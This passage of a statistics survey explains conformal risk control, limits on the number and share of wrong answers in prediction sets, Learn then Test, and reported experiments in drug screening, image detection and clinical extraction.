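λ̂ = inf { λ : (B + L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α },

the least cautious setting that satisfies the condition, or the most cautious one available if none does. Then E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α. To recover the threshold for false positives, set λ = −t, so that a more cautious setting means a lower threshold. Different losses produce different methods:

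| Loss on one question | Maximum | Resulting guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the set misses the right answer, otherwise 0 | 1 | coverage, as in split conformal prediction |
| Share of the right answers that the set misses | 1 | average recall |
| Number of wrong answers | B | k-FP validity |
| 1 if there are more than k wrong answers, otherwise 0 | 1 | (k, δ)-FP validity |

For the losses in the first two rows, being cautious means returning more answers. For the other two it means returning fewer.

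The method isn't much stricter than it has to be. If the questions are independent, the loss is not prone to jump at any particular setting, and the limit is low enough to matter, the average loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). No better bound holds for every loss. With k = 1, B = 10 and 99 calibration questions, the average number of wrong answers is then between 0.8 and 1. When the loss has a maximum of 1 and the calibration set is large, the average loss is very close to the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a program missed. With 1,000 calibration images, the average share missed over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%. With the same limit and 4,000 calibration images, the average for objects in everyday photographs was 9.96%.

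The guarantee can fail completely if the loss is not monotone. The same paper constructs losses whose average comes arbitrarily close to the maximum B, whatever limit the user asked for. The failure occurs at the comparison between T_k and t*. The method's threshold is stricter than the ideal one, which is harmless only if stricter thresholds never have higher losses. The share of wrong answers does not meet this condition, since it can rise when a list gets shorter, as in the Austria example.

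Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, separates the proof into two parts to see what can replace monotonicity. The general part compares the rule based on n questions with a reference rule based on all n + 1. If the first rule's average loss exceeds the second's by at most β, and the second's is at most α − β, then the first's is at most α. For monotone losses, β is zero and the result is the original theorem. For other losses, β has to be bounded or estimated, and the user must either accept a weaker limit or run the method with a stricter target.

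### What a limit on the average allows

Limiting the average number of wrong answers to k still allows some sets to have many. By Markov's inequality, a set has m or more wrong answers with probability at most k/m. With k = 1, up to half of all sets could have two or more wrong answers, and up to a tenth could have ten. The bound of a tenth is attainable when B = 10, because the average is exactly 1 if the method returns ten wrong answers to one question in ten and none to the others.

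A limit on the average number of wrong answers also gives (k, δ)-FP validity, through Markov's inequality, but the limit must be strict. To keep the chance of two or more wrong answers at 10%, the average must be at most 0.2. With B = 10 and n = 99, the calibration sets could then hold only 20 − 10 = 10 wrong answers in total. Direct calibration for k = 1 and δ = 0.1 permits as many as 180, with one for each of 90 questions and ten for each of the other nine. It can permit more because it takes into account how mistakes cluster, whereas Markov's inequality has to hold for every possible pattern.

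Those 180 wrong answers also show the weakness of the (k, δ) limit, which ignores how far a set exceeds k. In the worst case, the average number of wrong answers is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, nearly double what the average limit with k = 1 would allow. A user for whom every additional wrong answer does harm may therefore prefer the average limit, while a user who only needs most sets to contain few wrong answers may prefer the (k, δ) limit.

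It is also possible to limit the average number of wrong answers in the worst tenth of sets. In finance, this kind of measure is known as conditional value-at-risk. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, show that conformal risk control can bound it after a change of loss. For the worst tenth, replace each count L with

c + 10 × max(L − c, 0),

where the user fixes the number c without looking at the calibration data. This new loss is still monotone, and its average is never below the quantity of interest, so limiting one limits the other.

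Suppose B = 10, n = 99, c = 2, and the limit is an average of five wrong answers in the worst tenth. The maximum of the new loss is 2 + 10 × 8 = 82, so the calibration losses may add up to 500 − 82 = 418. The 99 questions contribute at least 2 each, or 198 in all, which leaves 220. Each wrong answer beyond the second on a question adds 10, so the calibration questions may have 22 such answers in total. Yeh and colleagues applied their tail limit to the financial losses of a battery storage operator. How much recall it would leave in a set of answers is an open question.

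### Choosing how many candidates to keep

The number B enters the average limit as a charge for the one question whose answers nobody knows. A longer list of candidates means a larger charge and a smaller allowance for everything else. For k = 1, the calibration sets may contain this many wrong answers:

| Candidates kept (B) | 99 calibration questions | 999 calibration questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 (0.91 per question) | 990 (0.99 per question) |
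| 50 | 50 (0.51 per question) | 950 (0.95 per question) |
| 100 | 0 | 900 (0.90 per question) |

The allowance per question is k − (B − k)/n, which approaches k as the calibration set grows. If B exceeds k(n + 1), every set is empty. Fisch and colleagues therefore advise keeping B far below k(n + 1), which in some tasks means cutting the list of possible answers drastically. For text that a language model generates, the possible answers are endless, so some cut is unavoidable.

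The drawback of a short list is that the method can never return a right answer that ranks below position B. With B = 5, it could find at most five of Austria's neighbours, however many wrong answers the limit allowed. The user should fix B in advance or choose it on separate data. Trying several values on the calibration questions and keeping the one that returns the most answers would tune the method to those questions, so the new question would no longer be exchangeable with them.

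Under (k, δ)-FP validity, B does not affect the threshold in this way, because the unseen question counts as a single failure however many wrong answers it has. A longer list then only adds computing time.

Adding B to the total is often stricter than necessary. Suppose the score is just the size of the set, so the method returns the same number of top-ranked candidates for every question. With eight calibration questions, B = 10 and k = 1, it returns nothing, although returning only the top candidate could never produce more than one wrong answer. Yeh and colleagues let the maximum loss depend on the threshold, so a set of one candidate adds only 1 to the total. Even if the top candidate were wrong for all eight calibration questions, the total would be 8 + 1 = 9, which divided by nine questions meets the limit of 1. This refinement helps less with the sum or maximum score, because a model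 might give ten wrong answers probabilities close to 1, and all ten would pass even a strict threshold.

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) recovers some of the unused allowance in another way. Its procedure, recertification, starts with any valid rule. For every possible new question, it holds out each of the n + 1 questions in turn, applies the old rule to the other n, and adds up the losses on the held-out questions. Bai and Ramdas prove that a rule is valid for all exchangeable data exactly when this total never exceeds (n + 1)α, so any shortfall is allowance that the old rule leaves unused. Recertification divides the shortfall equally among the n + 1 questions, then loosens the setting as far as those shares permit for every possible new question.

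The new rule keeps the guarantee and is never more conservative than the old one. Bai and Ramdas tested it on photographs from 100 categories, with only 50 calibration images and a limit of 15% on the average loss. Standard conformal risk control had an average loss of 14.21%. Repeated recertification raised the loss to 14.95% and reduced the average prediction set from 10.77 labels to 8.92.

Equal shares may not help for counts of wrong answers, however. A share can't exceed k, and all B wrong answers to a new question might enter just above the old threshold. Unless the user can rule out such questions, the threshold has to stay where it is. A larger calibration set is the simpler remedy.

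### Why the sets are nested

Ten candidates can form 1,024 sets, and 100 candidates can form more than 10³⁰. Nesting reduces the search to B sets. This restriction loses little if the estimated probabilities are good, because the j most probable candidates then contain more right answers on average than any other j candidates.

The guarantee holds even when the sets aren't nested, because FPᵢ(t) is the largest number of wrong answers in any passing set, and that maximum never falls as t rises. Conformal risk control uses the same technique more generally. When a loss isn't monotone, the user can calibrate on the highest loss at the current setting or any more cautious one. This changes nothing for nested sets, since the largest passing set already has the most wrong answers, but it can make calibration more cautious for an arbitrary collection. A single set with many wrong answers and a misleadingly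 low score then determines the count for the whole question.

Without nesting, it is also harder to decide which passing set to return. The largest one may not have the highest recall, so the user must rely on the model's estimates to choose. But the method could skip a doubtful candidate and keep better ones below it. For example, it could drop Croatia from the Austria list while keeping Slovakia and the Czech Republic. This could be especially useful with a score that accounts for contradictions between answers, but Fisch and colleagues didn't test such a search.

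### Setting k from a budget

Because k limits the number of wrong answers, a user who knows what each one costs can calculate k from a budget. Fisch and colleagues suggest k ≈ Q/c, where Q is the budget for wrong answers and c is the cost of each. A laboratory that can afford to waste $10,000 per search on failed tests, at $500 each, would set k to 20. The total bill can exceed $10,000, because the set may also contain any number of molecules that work, and testing those costs money too.

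The guarantee for k = 20 limits the average number of failures across searches, so a single search may well produce 40. A laboratory that would have to shut down after overspending once should use the (k, δ) limit, with k = 20 and a δ that reflects how much risk it can accept. If a laboratory can tolerate more failures when it has more successes, a limit on the share of wrong answers fits better than a limit on their number.

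The guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as searches, but a laboratory usually calibrates once and applies the same threshold to every later search. If its calibration questions happened to be easy, the threshold will be too loose each time, and more searches won't correct this. With 99 independent calibration questions, δ = 0.1 and no tied scores, the long-run share of searches that stay within the limit has a standard deviation of about three percentage points across calibration sets. Many laboratories would therefore get 87% or 93% instead of 90%. With 999 questions, the standard deviation falls to about one point.

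## Drug screening, object detection and entity extraction: what the count limit delivered

How many right answers the sets keep depends on the model and the data, so Fisch and colleagues measured recall on three tasks.

In drug screening, each question is a pair of requirements, such as "has property A but not property B", and the candidates are molecules from ChEMBL, a public chemical database. Five neural networks jointly estimate the chance of each property from a molecule's structure. The program multiplies the chances of meeting the two requirements, as if the properties were independent. Training covered every property, but none of the test molecules or test pairs.

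The object detection task uses MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. An existing network, EfficientDet, proposes the candidates, each of which is a box with a predicted label for the object inside. A candidate counts as right if its label matches that of a human-drawn box and the area the two boxes share is more than half the area they cover together.

Entity extraction is picking out names from sentences. A candidate is any run of consecutive words with a type, such as person or location. A sentence of 20 words has 210 such runs, and a network called PURE scores them all. Only exact matches count, so "Barack" alone is a wrong answer if the sentence says "Barack Obama".

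The tasks differ greatly in how many of the top 100 candidates are right:

| Task | Test questions | Right answers: median (16th to 84th percentile) | Questions with no right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug screening | 5,000 | 15 (3 to 50) | 0% |
| Object detection | 3,000 | 4 (2 to 11) | 1.1% |
| Entity extraction | 3,453 | 1 (0 to 3) | 20.2% |

Recall counts as zero when there is nothing to find, so average recall in entity extraction can't exceed 79.8%.

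Fisch and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 random splits of the test questions, using 80% for calibration and treating the other 20% as new questions. In drug screening this gives 4,000 calibration questions, so the correction for B = 100 is negligible. At k = 5, it lowers the average number of wrong answers allowed per calibration question only to 4.976. Random splitting also makes the questions exchangeable, so the sets should meet their limits if the theorem and the code are correct. They did, but this doesn't show how the method would do on questions from a new source. The recall figures are more informative than the fact that the sets met their limits.

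### Recall in drug screening

Fisch and colleagues compared five methods. Three use their calibration rule and differ only in whether they score a set with the DeepSets network, the sum score or the maximum score. Before computing the sum score, they corrected the model's probabilities with a standard rescaling. The fourth method builds inner sets at an error level strict enough to guarantee the same limit. The fifth, which many people would try first, returns a list of the same length for every question. They chose that length from average performance on the calibration questions, without the correction that a guarantee requires.

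The table gives average recall in percent. The first four rows limit the average number of wrong answers, and the other four require at most k wrong answers with probability 90%.

| Limit | Fixed length | Inner sets | Maximum | Sum | DeepSets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 5 | 29.8 | 2.5 | 27.5 | 34.1 | 36.1 |
| Average of 15 | 53.4 | 9.5 | 50.7 | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Average of 25 | 68.0 | 13.4 | 66.8 | 73.1 | 73.2 |
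| Average of 35 | 78.2 | 18.4 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 82.5 |
| At most 5 | 20.5 | 6.4 | 15.8 | 27.2 | 31.6 |
| At most 15 | 42.4 | 6.4 | 26.7 | 47.4 | 55.3 |
| At most 25 | 55.7 | 6.4 | 37.4 | 62.3 | 69.0 |
| At most 35 | 66.2 | 6.4 | 49.1 | 74.0 | 79.0 |

With the average number of wrong answers limited to 5, the DeepSets version returned 4.98 per question. Inner sets returned only 0.14, which explains their very low recall. Their recall stays the same throughout the lower half of the table because they are designed to exclude all wrong answers, whatever k is.

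Under the average limit, the second network adds only two percentage points to the sum score's recall at k = 5 and nothing by k = 35. Under the (k, δ) limit, it leads the sum score by 4.4 to 7.9 points. This larger lead is consistent with the sum score being weak under that limit because it ignores whether answers tend to be wrong together.

More surprisingly, the maximum score usually did worse than a list of fixed length. A likely reason is that recall gives every question equal weight. The maximum score applies the same probability cutoff to every question, which is a good way to collect as many right answers as possible in total. But when half the molecules meet a requirement, the cutoff produces a long list with many mistakes, and each extra hit adds only a fiftieth to that question's recall. When only three molecules meet a requirement, each hit adds a third, but the cutoff may exclude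 all three.

The comparison with fixed-length lists slightly overstates the new method's advantage. Under the (k, δ) limit, those lists had at most k wrong answers on 94.7% to 100% of questions when 90% would have been enough, so longer lists might also have met the limit. Under the average limit, they averaged only about half a wrong answer fewer than k.

The recall gained from each extra mistake allowed falls quickly as the limit rises. With DeepSets, raising the average limit from 5 to 15 adds 23.8 points of recall, but raising it from 25 to 35 adds only 9.3. For a laboratory that pays $500 per failed test, either increase adds up to $5,000 to the cost of a search.

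### Compared with a coverage guarantee

Fisch and colleagues also built outer sets, which contain every right answer with a target probability of 90%:

| Task | Answers per question | Wrong answers per question | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug screening | 86.6 | 63.6 | 97.2% |
| Object detection | 38.2 | 32.4 | 96.1% |
| Entity extraction | 2.31 | 0.77 | 75.0% |

In drug screening, the outer sets kept 87 of the 100 candidates on average, and 63.6 of those were wrong. At $500 per failure, the laboratory would waste $31,800 on each search. But when Fisch and colleagues allowed their own method the same number of wrong answers, its recall was 97.0%, about the same as the outer sets' recall.

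This is expected because the outer sets here apply one probability cutoff to every candidate, exactly as the maximum score does. Calibrating for coverage or for wrong answers only changes where that cutoff falls, and a given cutoff returns the same sets however it was chosen. Better scores, like the sum or DeepSets, can improve recall for the same number of wrong answers, while the calibration rule only lets the user choose that number in advance. Someone could also lower the coverage target until the sets looked short enough, but would have to find the right target by trial and error and would get no guarantee on wrong answers.

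In entity extraction, the model's outer sets had fewer than one wrong answer per sentence and already reached 75.0% recall out of a possible 79.8%. Fisch and colleagues average each method's performance over limits up to k = 100, and nearly all of those limits are too loose to matter for this task. In both object detection and entity extraction, their calibration rule generally gave higher recall than inner sets or fixed-length lists, even at low limits. The choice of score made less difference than in drug screening, where questions have more right answers.

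### Easy questions can hide hard ones

All these results are averages over questions. Suppose k = 5, half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the method returns ten answers to each. If all ten are right on easy questions and wrong on hard ones, the average is five wrong answers per question, so the sets are k-FP valid. But a user who asks only hard questions gets ten wrong answers every time, twice the limit.

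The (k, δ) limit has the same gap. If one question in ten is hard, the sets can contain more than k wrong answers on every hard question and still satisfy the limit with δ = 0.1.

Both limits are marginal guarantees, which hold on average over questions. Conditional validity is the stronger requirement that the limit hold for each question x separately:

E[FP | X = x] ≤ k for every x.

Unlike conditional coverage, a limit on the number of wrong answers is easy to guarantee, but guaranteeing it means missing many correct ones. A method that never returns more than five answers can't return more than five wrong ones, but if 50 molecules meet a common requirement, it finds at most five of them.

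A similar imbalance arises in practice. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 to extract facts such as drug names and side effects from 1,000 official US drug labels. Another model, GPT-5-mini, checked the results against the labels. Only 2.3% of the 110,664 extractions were wrong, so a 5% limit on the overall error rate allowed every extraction to be accepted. But in the sections on use in children, 25.7% were wrong. Those sections contained fewer than 2% of the extractions but about a fifth of the errors. When Shrestha and Kim set a separate threshold for each section, no threshold met the 5% limit for use in children, so all of those extractions went to human reviewers. The method also rejected 59.8% of the extractions about drug interactions.

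Calibrating each group separately is a partial remedy when the user knows the groups beforehand. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) does this for regions of a medical image, and limits the share of segmentation errors that come without a warning. For a limit on the average number of wrong answers, every group would need enough calibration questions. With k = 5 and B = 100, a group with fewer than 19 calibration questions gets only empty sets, and a group with 100 may average up to 4.05 wrong answers per calibration question. Separate calibration also doesn't reveal hard questions scattered across the groups.

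### Checking by the size of the set

Fisch and colleagues looked for hidden failures by grouping questions according to how many answers the method returned. They adapted this check from a coverage measure that they credit to Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*. For the average limit, the size-stratified violation is

max over size groups of max(average FP in the group − k, 0).

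The measure is zero if no group exceeds the limit on average. For the (k, δ) limit, it instead uses the share of each group's sets that have more than k wrong answers, minus δ.

If the limit held for every question separately, it would also hold on average within any group of questions with sets of similar size. A violation well beyond chance is therefore evidence that conditional validity fails. DeepSets typically had much smaller violations than the sum and maximum scores, though in some cases their size depended strongly on k. DeepSets therefore has an advantage over the sum score even where recall is the same, because it spreads mistakes more evenly.

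Fixed-length lists and inner sets also had small violations, but this is only weak evidence in favour of either method. A fixed-length list puts all questions in the same size group, so the check only repeats the overall average. Inner sets are often so short that they could hardly exceed the limit, and Fisch and colleagues note that a method that always returns an empty set has zero violation.

The same weakness explains why passing the check doesn't prove conditional validity. In the example with easy and hard questions, every set has ten answers, so all the sets fall into one group. That group averages five wrong answers, so the violation is zero. If the method returned nine answers to each easy question, the hard questions would form their own group and the violation would be five, even though the sets for hard questions would be the same as before.

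*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this failure for coverage, on simulated data in which some outcomes were much harder to predict than others. One method gave every input a prediction interval of the same width. Its overall coverage was about 90%, but coverage at individual inputs differed from the target by 9.8 percentage points on average. The size-based check returned 0.004, close to the zero that signals no problem. The search for the worst-covered group, which Cauchois and colleagues had used, detected the failure but also raised a false alarm. When sets had exactly 90% coverage at every input, it found a group with only 79%, because a search through many small groups will find some with low coverage by chance.

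Braun and colleagues propose training a classifier to predict, from the input alone, whether the set will contain the right answer. If coverage is 90% for every input, no classifier can beat a constant prediction of 90%. Their classifier beat it on the intervals of equal width and estimated the average deviation at 9.1 points, while the estimate for the perfect sets was close to zero. The same method should work for the (k, δ) limit, with a classifier that predicts whether a set has more than k wrong answers. It can't prove conditional validity either, since a weak classifier may miss an existing pattern.

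### Later uses of the count limit

No independent group appears to have repeated the three experiments, and much of the later work in neighbouring fields guards against missed answers rather than wrong ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) notes that programs for finding possible tumours in lung scans typically run at an average of one to four false positives per scan. A limit on the average number of wrong answers would turn this practice into a guarantee, but the paper applies conformal risk control to the nodules a program misses, presumably because a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) likewise ensures, with high probability, that a program proposes at least as many boxes as there are objects in the image.

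The most similar later method, from Mossina and Friedrich's *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025), outlines polyps. It starts from the area that a network marks as polyp and shrinks it until few wrong pixels remain. With probability 90%, the number of wrong pixels is at most a fraction τ of the area originally marked. This amounts to a (k, δ) limit in which k grows with the size of that original area. Because the original area stays fixed as the outline shrinks, the loss is monotone and the usual proof applies.

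They calibrated on 250 images, tested on as many again, and repeated this ten times. These are the results when they shrank the area by raising the network's probability cutoff:

| Wrong pixels allowed (τ) | Images within the limit before calibration | Images within the limit after calibration | Share of the marked area kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.9% | 93.1% | 70.1% |
| 1% | 16.5% | 92.6% | 53.2% |
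| 0.1% | 0.5% | 91.4% | 47.3% |

About 87% of the marked area was initially correct, so even the loosest limit removed many correct pixels. Shaving layers off the edge of the marked area, which doesn't require the network's probabilities, kept only 11.2% of the area at the strictest limit. The limit also allows the remaining area to be entirely wrong, as long as it is small. If the network marks 1,000 pixels and τ is 1%, a result with only eight pixels, all wrong, meets the limit. Mossina and Friedrich show one image where only wrong pixels remained.

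A laboratory with a single budget for a whole batch of candidates may also want one limit for the batch, rather than a limit on each search. In *Batch Predictive Inference*, Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2024) bound the probability of more than k wrong selections across all the new cases, and use the method to pick promising pairs of drugs and biological targets. The method can still give useful results when the batch is larger than the calibration set.

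Other work on molecular screening now limits the share of failures rather than their number. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) limits the false discovery rate among the selected compounds.

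## Limiting the share of wrong answers

The share of wrong answers is harder to limit than the number, because it can fall as well as rise when a list grows. It does both for the countries that border Austria:

| Countries returned | Last one added | FDP | Highest FDP of this or any shorter list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | Slovenia | 0 | 0 |
| Top 6 | Croatia (wrong) | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Top 7 | Slovakia | 1/7 | 1/6 |
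| Top 8 | Czech Republic | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| Top 9 | Poland (wrong) | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Top 10 | Liechtenstein | 1/5 | 2/9 |

The list of ten meets a limit of 1/5, but the list of nine doesn't. A slightly stricter threshold can therefore break the limit by dropping Liechtenstein. The proof of conformal risk control doesn't allow for this. One such question hardly affects an average over 1,000, and the guarantee fails badly only if the losses are much more erratic.

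### How conformal risk control can fail

When Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced conformal risk control, they gave a counterexample with such losses. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) work out exactly how large the error becomes.

Suppose a method has m possible settings, plus a final one that returns nothing and so has no loss. At each of the m settings, every question has a loss of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of all other settings and questions. The m settings are equally bad, and p is above the target α. Conformal risk control goes through them in order and picks the first one whose calibration losses look low enough. If q is the chance that a bad setting passes by luck, at least one of them passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. The average loss on a new question is then

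p × (1 − (1 − q)^m).

With 20 calibration questions, α = 0.2 and p = 0.5, a setting passes if at most three of its 20 losses are 1. Each setting has a 0.13% chance of passing. The average loss is 0.06 with 100 settings, 0.36 with 1,000 and 0.50 with 10,000. The last two are well above the target of 0.2.

The same thing happens when someone tries thousands of worthless trading strategies on old prices and finds one that would have made money. Monotone losses prevent this because a setting can look good only if every more cautious setting looks at least as good, so the settings don't get separate chances to look good by luck. More calibration data also helps. With 100 calibration questions instead of 20, the average loss would stay below 0.001 even with a million settings. Aldirawi and colleagues show that the calibration set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of settings.

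Calibrating on the highest loss at the current or any more cautious setting, shown in the last column of the table, restores the ordinary guarantee. For Austria the change has little effect. But if the top-ranked answer to a question is wrong, the list of one has an FDP of 1, and the highest FDP stays at 1 even if nine right answers follow. If a model's first choice is wrong on 30% of questions and the target is 10%, the method must return nothing for at least two thirds of the questions with a wrong first choice, however good the rest of their lists are. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore recommend this method only for losses that are already nearly monotone.

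### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid the problem by judging each threshold separately. A model first learns to score answers, and statistical tests then decide which thresholds are safe to use. For the FDR, the procedure is:

1. Choose a list of thresholds before looking at the calibration data, for example 100 evenly spaced values.
2. For each threshold, take as the null hypothesis that its FDR is above the target α. Rejecting the hypothesis certifies the threshold.
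3. Compute the average FDP of the calibration questions at that threshold, and convert it into a p-value. A low p-value means that such a low average would be unlikely if the FDR were above α.
4. Apply a multiple-testing correction that keeps the chance of certifying any bad threshold to at most δ.
5. Use any certified threshold. For the FDR this would normally be the loosest, which returns the most answers. If no threshold passes, return only empty sets.

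The resulting guarantee is

P(every certified threshold has an FDR of at most α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The guarantee holds for all the certified thresholds at once, so the user can choose among them with the same calibration data, for example by picking the one with the highest recall.

The probability is over the draw of the calibration set. With δ = 0.1, a laboratory that calibrates once has a 90% chance of getting a threshold whose long-run FDR meets the target. In the other 10% of cases, the guarantee sets no limit. The FDR is still an average over questions, so a low rate on easy questions can offset a high rate on hard ones. The method needs independent draws from a single source, which is a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability.

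### How low the observed share has to be

A simple way to get a p-value is Hoeffding's inequality. It says that the average of n independent losses between 0 and 1 falls ε or more below its true mean with probability at most exp(−2nε²). If the observed average FDP is R and lies below α, the p-value is exp(−2n(α − R)²). For a single threshold, this is at most δ when

α − R ≥ √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is √(2.303/2,000), or about 0.034, so a target of 10% requires an observed share of about 6.6% or less. This margin shrinks to 0.011 with 10,000 calibration questions. With 115 or fewer, it exceeds 0.1, so even a threshold with no wrong answers on the calibration questions would fail the test.

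Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for losses that vary as much as possible between 0 and 1. Losses that average only 10% can't vary that much. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a sharper p-value, which combines Hoeffding's work with a result by Vidmantas Bentkus. For R ≤ α it is the smaller of

exp(−n h(R, α)) and e × P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR⌉),

where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), and Bin(n, α) is the number of successes in n independent trials with success probability α. With this p-value, 22 calibration questions without a mistake are enough to certify a threshold at a 10% target and δ = 0.1.

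The multiple-testing correction adds to the margin. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of m thresholds at δ/m. For a 10% target, 1,000 calibration questions and δ = 0.1, these are the highest observed shares that pass:

| p-value | One threshold tested at δ | Bonferroni correction for 100 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 6.6% | 4.1% |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 8.2% | 6.8% |

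Fixed sequence testing achieves the figures in the middle column even with many thresholds. It tests the thresholds from strictest to loosest, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. Because it never skips a threshold, it can't certify any bad threshold without first certifying the earliest bad one in the sequence. That requires the earliest bad threshold to have a p-value of at most δ, which happens with probability at most δ.

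When the loss isn't monotone, stopping at the first failure can miss usable thresholds. If a model's most confident answers are often wrong, the FDR may be high at strict thresholds and lower at looser ones, which add more right answers to the list. The procedure then stops before testing the looser thresholds. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several points along the sequence and dividing δ among them. With 20 starting points and 1,000 questions, each test uses a level of 0.005, which raises Hoeffding's margin from 0.034 to 0.051. A more general version passes the error allowance of each certified threshold on to its neighbours.

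The same tests can enforce several limits at once. For example, to require both an FDR below 10% and recall above 50%, the user computes a p-value for each requirement and keeps the larger one, so a threshold passes only if there is enough evidence for both.

### A test on photographs

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on MS-COCO, using an existing network called TResNet to give a probability for each kind of object. They calibrated on 4,000 photographs and tested on another 1,000, repeating this for 100 random splits, with a target FDR of 20% and δ = 0.1. Fixed sequence testing came very close to the permitted error. An alternative that bounds the FDR at all thresholds simultaneously, without separate tests, also met the target but was much more conservative than necessary. Their calculations suggest that it stays very conservative until there are around 100,000 calibration examples.

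In a second run, the FDR limit was 50%. The median set had six labels with fixed sequence testing and five with the Bonferroni correction, and the largest tenth of sets had 13 or more labels with either method. The small difference makes sense, since 4,000 calibration questions already make the margins narrow. The choice of test would matter more with only a few hundred labelled questions.

### Correcting conformal risk control

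Learn then Test is often more cautious than a user needs, because it protects against an unlucky calibration set. For users who need only a limit on the average loss, two papers from 2026 examine how far ordinary conformal risk control can miss its target when the loss isn't monotone.

Angelopoulos bases the answer on stability, meaning how much the result changes when one question joins or leaves the calibration set. Take all n + 1 questions, including the new one. Leave out each in turn, choose a threshold from the other n, and record the loss on the question left out. Then compare the average of those losses with the average loss at a threshold chosen from all n + 1 questions. The method is β-stable if

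E[average left-out loss] ≤ E[average loss at the threshold from all questions] + β.

The expected loss on a new question is then at most α + β. Lowering the target to α − β brings this bound back to α if β stays the same at the new target.

The size of β depends on the loss. Angelopoulos proves a bound for smooth losses, which change gradually with the threshold. If L is the fastest rate at which the loss on any question can change, and s is the slope of the average loss where it crosses the target, then β is at most L/(s(n + 1)). For example, if L is five times as large as s and there are 499 calibration questions, β is at most 0.01. The bound also requires the average loss to stay clearly above the target at all looser thresholds, because otherwise removing one question could move the chosen threshold a long way.

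The FDP of a short list isn't smooth, since it jumps whenever an answer enters. For any loss between 0 and 1, smooth or not, Angelopoulos also gives a bound that applies when the user chooses from a fixed grid of thresholds. Aldirawi and colleagues prove a tighter one. For m settings and n independent calibration questions, the average loss exceeds the target by at most

D = √( ln(2m) / (2n) ) + 1 / ( 2√(2n ln(2m)) ).

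Their proof applies Hoeffding's inequality at every setting and adds up the chances of error. If all the observed averages are close to the true ones, the method can't pick a setting that is much worse than it looks. For a grid of about 100 settings, the two formulas give these limits on the excess:

| Calibration questions | Angelopoulos | Aldirawi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.075 | 0.056 |
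| 5,000 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.018 |

The grid can be fairly fine, because doubling it to 200 settings raises the second figure for 1,000 questions only from 0.056 to 0.061. Aldirawi and colleagues also construct losses for which the excess is of order √(log m / n), so a better proof could improve the constants but not the rate. For losses that change gradually, they give a bound that doesn't depend on grid size.

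To guarantee the original target, a user can subtract D from it. With 1,000 questions and a target of 10%, the corrected target is 4.4%, and after the allowance for the unseen question the observed share can be at most 4.3%. Learn then Test can give the same kind of guarantee while allowing a higher observed share. If the user runs it with a target of 9% and δ = 0.01, the average FDR over calibration sets is at most 0.99 × 0.09 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0991, even if the FDR is 100% whenever a calibration set leads to an FDR above 9%. With the sharper p-value and fixed sequence testing, an observed share of 6% then passes, provided that no stricter threshold has failed first. For the FDR, Learn then Test therefore seems a better choice than the worst-case correction at this sample size.

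### What the corrections do in practice

Worst-case bounds are a poor guide to typical data, so Angelopoulos also estimated β directly with the bootstrap, which involves drawing new calibration sets at random from the existing one and measuring how much the losses change when a question is left out. Angelopoulos applied this to the 1,798 polyp images from the earlier experiments, limiting the average share of marked pixels that didn't belong to a polyp. With 500 calibration images, the estimate of β was about 0.00007. Conformal risk control gave almost identical results with and without the correction, and Learn then Test gave more cautious results than either.

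This is good evidence that the counterexample is far from ordinary image data. An image has thousands of pixels, so one more pixel usually changes the FDP very little. When a program gives each photograph a single label, each loss jumps, and the bootstrap estimate was higher but still only 0.006 with 1,000 calibration examples. The estimate has no finite-sample guarantee, so subtracting it from the target gives a well-supported approximation, not a proof.

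Aldirawi and colleagues report more trouble for the uncorrected method, but their experiments are harder to interpret. One used simulated data and a loss with a wave added to make it strongly non-monotone. With 10,000 calibration questions and a target of 0.15, the uncorrected method exceeded the target on the test data in 10.5% of 400 runs, the bootstrap correction in about 3%, and their own correction in none. The other used MS-COCO and a loss that combined missed objects with a penalty for long lists. The results over 3,000 random splits, with a target of 0.33, were:

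| Method | Splits with a test loss above the target | Average number of boxes returned |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 48% | 5.1 |
| Highest loss at this or any more cautious setting | 2% | 12.6 |
| Target reduced by D | 1% | 8.7 |

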